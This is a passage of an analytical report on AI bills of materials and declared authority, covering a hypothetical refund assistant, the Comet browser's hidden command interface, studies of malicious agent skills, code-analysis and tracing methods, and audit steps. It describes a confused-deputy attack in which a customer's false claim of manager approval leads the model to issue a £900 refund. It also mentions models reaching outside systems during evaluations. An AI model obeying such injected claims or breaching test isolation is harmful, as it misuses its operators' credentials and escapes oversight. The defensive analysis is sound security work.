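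These judgements are much less reliable than the percentages suggest. Three doctoral students labelled 311 moves, and SkillPrivus agreed with them 83.2% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another. But most moves are harmless, so two raters will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and the published value of 0.35 implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement.

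The figure for whole skills is also very sensitive to small errors, because the average skill had 39 moves and was counted if even one was flagged. If SkillPrivus wrongly flagged 2% of moves at random, more than half of these skills would be flagged even if none had a real problem. Random errors can't explain the whole result, since the flagged skills averaged seven flags each. But one of the paper's examples looks doubtful. SkillPrivus flagged a skill for managing Zoom meetings partly because it sends credentials to Zoom's servers, which such a skill can hardly avoid.

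The Apple Health case is convincing without the statistics, because anyone can compare the skill's description with its instructions. It also shows why a list of permissions can't replace a statement of purpose. "Reads health data" would accurately describe both a skill that keeps the data on the user's computer and one that sends it to a stranger.

### The refund assistant's payment credential

The refund assistant's credential for the payment service permits refunds of any amount. The documented £100 limit appears only in the model's instructions.

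The documented limit correctly states the company's policy, which does not allow the assistant to make larger refunds by itself. A buyer would be wrong to conclude that the assistant is unable to make them. Suppose a customer writes that a manager has already approved a £900 refund. If the model treats the message as true and requests the refund, the payment service will accept the request because the credential is valid for that amount. The assistant would then be a confused deputy, using the company's credential to do what a customer wants.

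The refund limit is an instruction to a model, which is weaker evidence of the assistant's authority than a limit in conventional code. A reviewer could read and test a line of code that rejects larger amounts, then rely on it as an upper limit. But the customer's message goes to the same model as the instruction and may change what the model does. Until someone moves the limit out of the model's instructions, a cautious reviewer should record the assistant's authority as refunds of any amount.

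Hardy's remedy would be to give the assistant a credential that works only for refunds up to £100 and leave larger ones to a person with a separate credential. If the payment service doesn't offer limited credentials, the company could write a small program that holds the full credential and rejects larger requests unless somebody has approved them.

Even then, the limit would apply to each refund separately. The documents set no maximum on the number of refunds, so the assistant could make ten refunds of £100 to the same customer without exceeding its declared authority. A buyer who wants to know how much money is at risk would also need to ask for a limit on the total.

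## What counts as documented, and what a certificate covers

The refund assistant's documents name the payment service and state a £100 limit, but they don't mention that the assistant's credential permits refunds of any amount. People could reasonably disagree about whether that power is documented. The same disagreement arises over real products, and it affects how much a buyer can infer from a manual or a certificate.

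### What "undocumented" can mean

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, includes hidden functionality in its widely used catalogue of software weaknesses. A product has this weakness if it has a function that is not in its documentation, not in its specification, and not reachable in a way that is obvious to users and administrators. All three conditions must hold, so one sentence in a technical reference could take a function out of the category, even if no customer ever read it.

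Under the strict definition used here, a service invocation is undocumented only if no interface, capability or certification document mentions it. This strictness helps with counting, because two reviewers with the same documents should get the same answer. But the definition misses two other faults that can mislead a buyer just as badly.

| Fault | How it applies to the refund assistant |
|---|---|
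| No document mentions the function | The analytics endpoint and the translation service |
| A document mentions the function, but the person making the decision never sees that document | This would be true of the translation service if only the certification file named it and the customer received only the manual |
| The reader's document mentions the function but not its reach | The payment service, whose credential permits refunds above the documented £100 |

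A more useful standard for a buyer would count a function as documented for a particular reader if a document that reader receives names the function and gives its reach. Reach means what the function can do, to what, and with whose approval, which are also the three parts of a system's declared authority. A reviewer applying this standard has to say who the reader is, because a programmer with the interface reference may know all about a function that the person installing the product has never heard of.

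A developer might fairly object that no manual can describe the full reach of every part of a product. By the test suggested earlier for tool descriptions, an omission matters if knowing the fact would change somebody's decision. Few people would choose a browser because of how it stores images, but many would want to know if it could run programs on their computer.

### The Comet dispute of November 2025

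Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can carry out tasks on websites. *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, a report by SquareX, which sells browser security software, describes two extensions that came with the browser. One processed browser data and monitored the agent, and the other carried out the agent's actions. Neither appeared on the page where users manage their extensions, and users couldn't turn them off. SquareX also found an MCP interface that let the second extension run any command on the user's computer, which browsers normally prevent.

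Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reported that SquareX had no evidence that Perplexity was misusing the interface. Both extensions could communicate only with Perplexity's web addresses, so an attacker would first have to compromise one of those addresses or one of the extensions. SquareX was concerned that Comet users depended on the security of Perplexity's servers and staff to an extent they didn't know about and couldn't refuse.

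Perplexity called the report "entirely false" in a written reply quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. Its spokesperson said the "hidden" interface was just how Comet ran MCP servers on the user's machine. He said that users set up these servers themselves, specified the command to run, and had to confirm any further command. He also objected that SquareX's demonstration depended on a person installing malware by hand.

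SquareX answered that the demonstration was only one way to show what the interface could do. It said its researchers had not installed a local MCP server and had never seen a permission request, and that three outside researchers had reproduced the result.

The companies also disagree about what happened before publication. SquareX said it notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing back. According to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, Perplexity said that it couldn't open the bug report and that SquareX ignored its requests for access.

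SquareX published its findings on 19 November. Perplexity then disabled the interface in an unannounced update. By the following day, a spokesperson had acknowledged the update to Help Net Security and attributed it to an "abundance of caution".

Both companies accept that the interface existed and could run commands on the user's machine, but they still disagree about how realistic an attack was. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another security company, partly supported Perplexity, telling Security Buzz that the demonstrated attack required "clearing a significant bar" (*Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*).

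Perplexity and SquareX also disagree about consent, but both could be right because they may be describing two routes to the same interface. Perplexity described what happens when a user sets up a local server, while SquareX described what happened when the built-in extension made the call. The three replications would support SquareX's account of the extension, but SquareX is also the source for those.

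Security Buzz calls the interface undocumented, but SquareX complained of "limited official documentation", and its head of security research mentioned a few sample use cases, so the interface doesn't seem to have been strictly undocumented. If SquareX is right about consent, Perplexity mentioned the interface but not everything it could do, because a user who had read about local servers still wouldn't have known that a hidden extension could run commands without asking. If Perplexity is right, the interface didn't allow this, so there was no such ability to document. In either case, a user who looked at the extensions page would have seen an incomplete list.

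### A robot dog and a coding model

Two other cases are less contested, because the companies confirmed the main fact. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that Unitree Robotics had sold its Go1 robot dogs with a preinstalled remote access service. The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that outsiders could use it to locate the robots and watch live video from any that were online. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the service's management key, that it had shut the service down, and that newer models were unaffected. It also said many robots on the market came with such a service.

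The security advisory *CVE-2025-2894* identifies the service as CloudSail, from the company Oray, and classes it as hidden functionality under MITRE's definition. The advisory links to CloudSail's own documentation. A network engineer who already knew the name could have looked it up, but the documentation didn't help an owner who didn't know the robot contained CloudSail.

The Go1 is a robot rather than a language-model product, and the case is less clear-cut than some coverage suggests. Axios calls the vulnerability critical, but the advisory gives it a tentative score of 6.1 out of 10, which is medium on the standard scale. Makris told Axios he couldn't say whether Unitree had meant to create a way in or had just built the system carelessly, though the owners lacked the same information in either case.

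The other case concerns a base model, an existing model that a company trains further to make its own. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain them. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that the base took only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model, and Cursor's own training took the rest.

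VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* gives Cursor credit for that further training and argues that the base matters less than people might think. That may be true of the model's quality as a coding tool, but a buyer can't tell from a share of computing power whether a flaw in the base survived the later training. That figure also doesn't help a buyer whose rules restrict where its technology comes from.

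Friedman and Leiserson propose separate AI BOM fields for a model's supplier, its origin and its lineage (the models it derives from). With those fields, a buyer who got Composer 2 from Cursor could still see Kimi K2.5 in its lineage. To show why the distinction can matter legally, they point out that US government contractors must certify that they don't use hardware components from three particular Chinese companies. A similar rule for models would be unworkable if suppliers didn't know, or didn't disclose, which base model they had used.

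Developers can also be wrong about their own test environments. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had reached other organisations' real systems during evaluations the companies had believed were isolated.

### What an approval attaches to

An approval applies to one version of a system, an intended purpose, and the configuration described to the assessor, which is usually less than the product's name suggests. If any of these changes, the certificate may look the same but no longer cover the system in use.

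Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the conditions of use. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does this assessment itself, so there may be no outside certificate. A later change requires a new assessment if the provider didn't plan for it in the original one and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

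Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the system's version, any third-party tools or pre-trained systems the provider used, and the relevant changes made over the system's lifetime. It also requires a description of how the system "interacts with, or can be used to interact with, hardware or software" outside it, including other AI systems.

The words "can be used to" are valuable because they cover possible calls as well as observed ones. A provider who followed them carefully would describe a translation service even if the customer could later choose a different one. But Annex IV doesn't require a list of services, their addresses or a machine-readable format. A provider could write a paragraph about "third-party language services" and reasonably argue that it had complied.

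Friedman and Leiserson note that the Act doesn't specifically require an AI BOM. However, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to give "SBOM-type disclosures" to deployers, the organisations using them. That seems a generous reading, because the Annex IV documentation is for authorities and, where one is involved, an outside assessor. Deployers receive instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, capabilities and limits but need not include an inventory of components. A service could therefore appear in the technical documentation and still be undocumented for the deployer.

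These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The refund assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so its maker might never have to produce this documentation, although a buyer could still ask for it.

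The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) applies much more widely, to most products with digital elements sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the components that the developer includes directly. CISA's 2026 elements also call for indirect components. If the ten components missing from the refund assistant's SBOM were all indirect, the omissions alone wouldn't breach the EU minimum. Authorities can request the SBOM, but manufacturers don't have to publish it, so customers may not see it.

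The Cyber Resilience Act treats remote software as part of the product only if the product can't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer either designed it or is responsible for its development. A translation service built by the refund assistant's maker would probably qualify, but one that another company offers to the public generally wouldn't. The analytics endpoint probably wouldn't qualify, whoever built it, because the assistant can presumably issue refunds without it.

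### MCAS and the 737 MAX

An approval can cover the right version of a product but depend on evidence about an earlier one. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner included MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Official investigations found that MCAS became much more powerful during development. Boeing's initial safety assessment assumed that it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests.

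According to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, Boeing did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certification documents that detailed the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they didn't. MCAS played a part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

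Parts of the regulator knew about the larger limit, so a search for anyone who knew of it, or any text that mentioned it, might have been reassuring. But the people whose decisions depended on the figure didn't have it. The closest equivalent in an AI system would be a company that had an agent assessed with a restricted credential and later gave it an unrestricted one. The company could do this without changing the agent's code, model or manual.

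### What developers publish about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public about them as of 31 December 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, from its price to its safety tests, and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Eight of the 45 were about safety, and among those, 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty.

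| Type of agent | Number | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms for automating business tasks | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only four of the 30 agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system cards. Buyers of the others may have only the underlying model's card, which omits any tools added later, and 20 of the 30 agents could add tools through MCP. For 25 agents, the developer had published no internal safety test results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Nine had no documented guardrails (technical limits on harmful actions).

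Only five agents had no documented compliance standard, whereas ten had no documented safety framework. But the common compliance certificates don't establish which actions a particular agent can take. A SOC 2 report, for example, concerns a company's controls over matters such as data security.

HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build agents, has SOC 2 certification and has undergone a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in), but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for the test. Businesses using Breeze choose what their agents can do and whether actions need approval. HubSpot can't foresee every combination of these choices, and its customers can't inspect the model, so a certificate for the platform can't establish whether an agent built on it is safe.

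For Comet, the team found no safety evaluation specific to the agent and no third-party testing. Perplexity had published research on defending against malicious instructions in web pages, but the team found no documentation of other measures to contain the agent.

These findings cover what developers published, and the researchers didn't test the agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a summary of the Index, describes developers as "withholding" evidence of their safety practices. The Index doesn't quite support that word, because a blank entry could mean that a developer kept its test results private, shared them only with customers, or never ran the tests. The team gave developers four weeks to correct the Index's entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The missing information is still a problem for a buyer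 who has no other source.

The companies that make the underlying models have also become less open. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that they averaged 40 out of 100 on that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, down markedly from the year before.

### Disclosure by contract

A buyer can ask for more than the law requires. Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), a law firm's advice to manufacturers, recommends that contracts specify what an AI BOM must contain, including programming interfaces, cloud services and update mechanisms. The firm does not consider general language about security sufficient.

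Friedman and Leiserson's memo for the Institute for Security and Technology includes model wording for such a clause. The contractor would keep an inventory "of all components incorporated into or configured as part of AI systems", including tools and services. The inventory would have to let the contractor quickly work out whether a newly discovered flaw affects the system. The payment card industry already has a simpler rule, which requires an inventory of custom software and its third-party components.

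This clause is broader than the AI BOM that the same memo proposes. The memo's draft legislation lists 21 fields for officials to consider, all describing datasets or models. A supplier could fill in every field, attach a perfect SBOM, and never mention the translation service. The contract clause would catch that omission because it names services.

The clause has a weakness of its own because it requires the contractor to keep the inventory but not to hand it over. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that the buyer would rely on the contractor's word that the records exist and are adequate, with contract law and the law on false claims as a backstop. They see the clause as a step towards requiring an AI BOM. Their draft legislation would give officials 540 days to settle its minimum contents and another 180 days to write it into procurement rules.

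If a buyer has received the bill of materials and the product turns out to contain something it omits, the omission can itself be a breach of contract. The refund assistant's customer wouldn't then have to prove that sending usage data to an unlisted company had caused any damage.

Governments have started to use purchasing in this way, though not always for security. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes guidance under which US federal agencies must request an acceptable use policy and model, system or data cards from suppliers of language models. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable. The policy is meant to enforce the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles", and it still relies on suppliers to describe their own products in the cards.

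Suppliers have serious reasons to resist fuller disclosure, including trade secrecy. Friedman and Leiserson concede that many of the largest model developers treat their training data and model lineage as secrets, so the fields for this information will often be blank for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields and have suppliers mark missing information as unknown or undisclosed. A supplier could also certify a fact about its data, such as that it was collected under a data protection law, without revealing the data. Foley & Lardner suggest a third-party security review or escrow, in which a neutral party holds the information and releases it on agreed conditions.

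Protecting secrets is a much better reason to withhold a training recipe than to withhold the existence of a function. Perplexity could have told users, without giving a competitor anything of value, that a built-in extension had access to an interface for running local commands. The refund assistant's maker would have even less to lose by naming its analytics provider, since a customer who monitored its own network could discover the address anyway.

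The security objection is that attackers can use a list of powerful interfaces and outside services to decide where to look. Perplexity's spokesperson made a version of this argument when he predicted that SquareX's report would prompt many people to try their own attacks. The risk justifies leaving out technical details that only an attacker would need. But secrecy didn't protect the Go1, whose flaw two researchers found while tinkering with their own robots. Perplexity also disabled Comet's interface only after SquareX published its report. A supplier worried about attackers can give customers the full list in confidence and publish only what each function can do.

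Cost is a stronger objection. Friedman and Leiserson warn that without an agreed minimum, each customer may ask for the same information in a different form, suppliers will have to match their records to every version, and the industry may come to oppose the requirements altogether. They also worry that companies will spend money on data that does little to reduce risk. Both problems seem worst for the long lists of dataset and model fields. Someone who knows the refund assistant could describe its five outside services in an afternoon. Keeping the descriptions current would cost more, especially if the customer can change the translation provider without telling the maker.

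Even under the institute's wording, the refund assistant's maker could comply with the clause by listing the payment service in its inventory, yet leave out the most dangerous fact, that the credential permits refunds of any amount. A buyer could fix this by adding a sentence to the contract that requires the maker to state the most each credential allows and to give notice before anyone raises that limit.

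## What code analysis and run-time observation each miss

A supplier can disclose only the services and powers it knows about, and a buyer may not want to rely on the supplier's word. Either can examine the system by analysing its code without running it (static analysis) or by recording what it does while it runs.

### Following calls through the code

Static analysis of this kind starts at an entry point, such as the function that runs when a program starts. It follows function calls from there until it reaches a sensitive operation, such as opening a network connection. Capslock, which Google (2023) released for programs written in the language Go, does this in four steps:

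1. It starts with a map, prepared by its developers, from Go's standard library to a short list of capabilities. The map assigns a capability to each package and then makes exceptions for single functions. For example, the `os` package counts as "operating system", but its function for changing a file's owner counts as "files".
2. It reads the source code of a program and its libraries, and works out which functions can call which others. The result is a call graph.
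3. It searches the graph for paths from the program's functions to the functions in the map.
4. It reports each capability it found, with an example of a path that leads to it.

In one example, Google ran Capslock on Capslock's own code, and the report listed the capability to run other programs. The call path started at the main function, passed through four more functions, three of them in an outside library, and ended at a standard function that starts a program. An SBOM could list that library without showing that it can start programs. According to deps.dev, a Google service that publishes data on open-source packages, 9% of Go packages had an indirect dependency that used the standard package for running programs.

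A capability report is most useful for a library with a narrow job. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* gives the example of a date formatter with network access, which would deserve a closer look even if nobody had reported a flaw in it. Developers can also compare versions. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026), a tool built on Capslock, stops a build when the code or one of its libraries gains a capability.

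These comparisons would be less useful for the refund assistant. Google defines Capslock's network capability as any interaction with a network, including connections to other hosts, but it doesn't include addresses. The assistant already connects to several services, so an update that added another would not add a capability. To identify services, an analyser also has to look for the addresses that the code passes to its network functions.

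### Paths that never run and addresses that aren't in the code

Static analysis can report actions that never happen. Google's *Caveats* describes a function that reads a file only if one of its inputs is "true". Capslock treats any block of code as if it might run, so it reports that every caller of this function can read files, even one that always passes "false".

Capslock also can't analyse code written in C, or other programs that the code being analysed starts. It reports each of these as a separate capability, so a reader at least knows where the analysis stopped. Google lists one exception, data races, in which two parts of a program use the same variable at the same time without coordinating. Some data races could make a program do almost anything, and Capslock doesn't warn about them.

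Code analysis has more trouble finding services when the program works out an address or file name at run time. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which presents a static analyser for agent skills, acknowledges that the tool can recognise a well-known location for passwords but may miss a secret stored under an uninformative or generated name. Similarly, an analyser may find a network call but miss its address if that comes from a configuration file.

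Agents are harder to analyse because their code often doesn't call tools directly. The developer gives a framework (a library for building agents) a list of tools, and the model later chooses among them. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web or hand its task to another agent, which can send e-mail if a person approves. Conventional analysis may miss both the handover and the approval step. The paper's program, also called AgentFlow, recognises how five popular frameworks express such links and adds them to its graph. It still can't predict whether the model will search, hand over the task or send anything, so it includes every route that the agent's code allows. The team ran AgentFlow on 5,399 agent programs and found 238 cases in which untrusted text could reach a powerful tool, though a model may never take some of these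 routes.

### Watching a system run

To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the core of the operating system. On Linux, a facility called ptrace lets one program pause another at each system call and record the details. For a network connection, these include the process that made the call and the numeric address it tried to reach, whether that address came from the code, a configuration file or a language model.

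An outbound-traffic log is kept by a firewall or similar device at the edge of a network. It typically lists the time, the sending machine, the destination and the amount of data sent. The log includes traffic from programs that nobody thought to trace, provided the traffic passes through that device, but it often doesn't show which program on a machine sent the data. Neither the log nor tracing normally reveals what a program sent, because most programs encrypt their traffic first. If a numeric address belongs to a cloud company that hosts thousands of services, the reviewer also needs a record of the names that the machine looked up.

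In *Measuring Least Privilege*, Harvey describes an experimental version of Capslock for Rust that can either analyse a program's code or trace its system calls. He says the main weakness of tracing is that it covers only the code paths that run during the trace. A trace of one afternoon's work would miss the system calls made for a monthly report. Tracing also requires running the program, which is risky if nobody trusts it yet.

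The static analysis in Harvey's tool depends partly on run-time observation. It can't trace code past the point where Rust calls the standard C library, so it needs a map from Rust functions to capabilities. The team made the map by running the test suites for Rust's compiler and standard library and recording the system calls that each function made. If the tests never triggered a particular call, the map could lack it, and the static analysis would then miss it.

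### Five services from each method

Suppose a reviewer applies both methods to the refund assistant. The code analyser collects addresses as well as calls, and the trace covers a period of normal use.

| Service | Found by code analysis | Found by the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | Yes | Yes |
| Payment service | Yes | Yes |
| E-mail service | Yes | Yes |
| Usage analytics | Yes | Yes |
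| Crash-report service | Yes, through a dormant uploader | No |
| Translation service | No, because its address is in a configuration file | Yes |

Each method finds five services and together they find six, so each misses one that the other finds. Comparing only the totals would hide this difference. The uploader never ran during the trace, and the assistant doesn't seem to rely on it, so the crash-report service isn't a hidden dependency. It still belongs in the reviewer's findings because the code contains a path to this undocumented service, and a later update or settings change could activate that path.

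The overlap between the two methods can be used to estimate how many services remain undiscovered, but the estimate assumes that each method's misses are independent of the other's. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Their simplest formula multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap, which here gives 5 × 5 ÷ 4, or 6.25 services. That would suggest that the reviewer has found almost all of them. But if the configuration file named another service that the assistant called only when the translation service was down, both methods would probably miss it, and the estimate would still be 6.25.

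### Shell access in half the skills, or one in twelve

Pandey and colleagues used both methods in the study of 6,309 agent skills discussed earlier. Language models first inferred each skill's capabilities from its files. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded activity. Half the skills had appeared able to run shell commands, but the researchers observed shell use for only 518, about one in twelve.

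| Capability | Inferred from the files | Observed in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% | 518 skills (8%) |
| Sending data over a network | 31% | 286 (5%) |
| Accessing credentials | 13% | 344 (5%) |
| Writing files | 31% | 2,571 (41%) |

Their explanation is that a single session exercises few of the paths through a skill. That is plausible for the first three rows, but it can't explain why the sandbox recorded more file writing than the models inferred. The agent running the skills probably wrote many of those files without the skills requiring it.

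Running the same agent without the skill, as a control, could have separated the agent's habits from the skill's effects, but most skills had no control run. Instead, the team discarded any tool or process name that appeared for at least half of all skills. File writing appeared for 41%, so the team kept it. In the smaller group with control runs, the agent used the shell and read environment variables every time, even without the skill, so neither behavior is evidence about the skill in that group.

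The figure of 518 is puzzling because it is also the number of skills for which the sandbox recorded reads of environment variables, and the number whose files Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed. The paper doesn't explain the coincidence. Perhaps a batch of 518 skills ran under a different set-up that always recorded both shell use and reads of environment variables. The sandbox also recorded package managers or installers for 1,105 skills, and an agent would normally start those through a shell. "One in twelve" is therefore poor evidence of how many skills use a shell, although a single run probably still shows less than a skill can do.

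The sandbox had no open internet access, so a skill that needed a reply from an outside service might have stopped early. A check for missed cases turned up a family of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. The agent never ran the script because no other file in those skills refers to it, and the static phase had no detector for such scripts.

### When the two phases disagree

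Pandey and colleagues also compared which skills each phase flagged. "Threat" here means evidence of malicious intent, and "risk" means exposure to harm regardless of the author's intent.

| Flagged by | Threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both phases | 11 | 978 |
| Static analysis only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Sandbox only | 33 | 708 |
| Either phase | 336 | 3,339 |

Of the skills that had any risk finding, only 29% were flagged by both phases. Which phase flagged more skills depended on the type of problem. Static analysis reported unvetted third-party components for 703 skills and the sandbox for one, whereas the sandbox more often reported a compromise that could spread beyond the part where it began (730 skills against 526). The team concludes that the phases detect different things, rather than imperfectly measuring the same thing.

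This makes sense for the third-party components, since reading the files can reveal an unpinned library that a short session never uses. But Claude models read the files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro assessed nearly all the sandbox records. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the models, and the study can't show how much. The sandbox's 33 extra threats are particularly weak evidence because the sandbox reported only three patterns of threat, two of which were already known to produce false alarms.

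In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a study of malicious skills, sandbox evidence improved detection more than static evidence did. Using both kinds of evidence caught five more malicious skills than sandbox evidence alone, with no new false alarms. However, each skill ran only once, and according to the paper, the agent might act differently on another run.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) estimates how many malicious skills a sandbox misses. Static analysis flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills as suspect, and a sandbox confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of the suspects. Two researchers then reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspects and judged 1.9% to be malicious. At that rate, the sandbox missed about 78 malicious skills and found roughly two thirds of those among the suspects (157 of 235). Catching the others would have required monitoring over several sessions. The estimate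 also excludes the 94,093 skills that never reached the sandbox because static analysis hadn't flagged them.

### A bill of materials made during the run

If code and behaviour reveal different facts, one response is to update the bill of materials while the software runs. In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that does this with three rule-based programs, which they call agents. One lists the software before a job starts, another detects libraries that load during the job, and the third assesses whether known vulnerabilities matter in that environment. The framework takes an inventory at the start, after the job has loaded its dependencies, and just before the job writes its results, then merges the three inventories.

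The benchmark used three data analysis jobs: anonymising data in R, processing data in Python, and training simple models in both languages. The paper's limitations section mentions five workloads, including jobs on graphics processors, but the benchmark describes only these three. The framework scored 98.6% for reproducibility and added about 4% to processor use. ReproZip, the best of the three existing tools tested, scored 87.4%.

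The reproducibility score measures how closely a repeated job matches the original in its results, software environment and vulnerability assessments. Since the other tools don't assess vulnerabilities, the paper also reports each part's score separately. For the software environment, the part most relevant to an inventory, the framework scored 100% and ReproZip 94.7%.

None of these figures measures how many more dependencies the framework found than an ordinary SBOM generator would. The paper defines a suitable measure, the share of dependencies in use that the inventory lists, but the results tables don't include it. The closest result is a 14% rise in the rate of missed components when the team removed the program that makes the initial inventory. When they removed the program that watches for late-loading libraries, the inventory lost those libraries, but the paper doesn't report how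 many.

A perfect score on the missing measure would mean only that the framework found everything on the reference list, which consists of the modules and libraries that loaded during the run. The measure doesn't count libraries that would load only on a different input, or any network destinations. The framework seems a sensible way to record what a particular job used, but the published results give no reason to expect it to find every service a system could call.

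### Can anyone show that an inventory is complete?

The failures described so far suggest a general argument:

1. Whoever compiles an inventory takes it from some source, such as manifests, code, a trace or a developer's memory.
2. Each source omits a class of facts.
3. Some bindings, such as the choice of a service's address, don't exist until somebody uses the system.
4. Therefore, nobody can show that an inventory is complete.

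The first premise is hard to dispute. The second has good support for every source considered here, since manifests omit copied-in code, code omits addresses supplied later, and a trace omits paths that didn't run. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, because one source can supply what another omits. The refund assistant's six services might be the full set, but the reviewer has no independent list to check them against.

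The argument relies mostly on its third premise. An examination today cannot identify a translation provider that the customer will choose next month, or a tool that an MCP server will add next month. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) makes a related distinction between the skills available in a repository and those selected, activated or excluded in a particular run. Even an accurate inventory of the repository may not show what happened in any one run.

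A buyer usually wants to know what a system may contact for as long as it is in use, so an inventory that leaves out future bindings is incomplete for that purpose. If the inventory is meant only to describe the system at a stated time, it isn't incomplete, because those bindings don't exist yet. A careful reviewer may well be able to list everything a small program can contact if the program has fixed settings, loads nothing later and uses no model to choose its actions.

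No algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will contact an unlisted service, though this limit can make the problem sound worse than it is. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies the same limit for any non-trivial question about what a program computes, and a similar proof covers network calls. For any program P that makes no network calls, one can write a new program that runs P and then contacts an unlisted service. The new program contacts the service only if P finishes. An analyser that was always right about unlisted services could therefore tell whether any such P would finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in general.

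The theorem rules out a perfect analyser for all programs. It doesn't show that any particular program is beyond analysis, and it allows an analyser that sometimes reports "possibly". Capslock avoids the problem this way, by assuming that any block of code might run. The theorem also has little to do with the refund assistant's translation service, where the obstacle is missing information. Even a perfect analyser couldn't work out an address from a configuration file that nobody has written yet.

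### Restricting a system to a fixed list

The best reply to the argument is that a buyer may not need to find every dependency. Suppose the company running the refund assistant sets its firewall to block every destination except the order database, payment service, e-mail service, analytics endpoint and translation service. If all the assistant's traffic passes through the firewall and the rules work, the assistant can't connect directly to anything else, whatever its code contains. Even if the crash-report uploader started running, its reports wouldn't leave the network.

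This reply works for direct connections. It replaces a claim that is very hard to prove ("these are all the services it uses") with one that an engineer can test ("it can't connect to any others"). It also handles late binding, because if somebody switches to a new translation provider, the calls fail until the company adds the provider to the list, so the change is hard to overlook.

Code analysis can help set some of these limits. The talk *using capslock analysis to develop seccomp filters for rust and other services* proposes combining Capslock with seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks chosen system calls. A seccomp filter can stop a program from opening any network connections, but it can't distinguish between destinations, so enforcing a list of approved services still requires a firewall or something similar.

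Someone also has to find out which services belong on the list. If the company had allowed only the three services in the assistant's documents, translations would have failed on the first day. Such a failure is a fairly easy way to find an undocumented service, but in some systems the interruption could do serious harm. Allowing only listed services suits the refund assistant, which needs the same few services every day, much better than a research agent that has to open web pages nobody can name in advance.

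A fixed list also limits only the first connection. The translation company can pass text to a subcontractor, and the e-mail service will deliver a message to any address. An MCP server on the list can add a tool that contacts a new service. The firewall also doesn't limit the requests the assistant can send to an approved service, so a £900 refund request would go to the same permitted address as one for £90.

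## How to audit a bill of materials against declared authority

An audit compares what the refund assistant's documents allow it to do with what its code, settings and credentials make possible. The results can guide the firewall's list of approved services and reveal powers that the list doesn't limit. The order of the steps matters. For example, a reviewer who checks a credential against the manual before recording which version is running may be comparing one version's credential with another version's manual.

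| Step | Evidence it needs | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the exact version and configuration | Hashes of the package, settings and model instructions, and dated copies of tool descriptions | What code a remote service is running |
| 2. Write the declared authority as rows | Manual, interface descriptions, certification file | Whether the documents are correct |
| 3. Correct the component list | The finished package | Whether the system relies on each component |
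| 4. Map components to capabilities and services | Code analysis and a record of the system running | Services that both methods miss |
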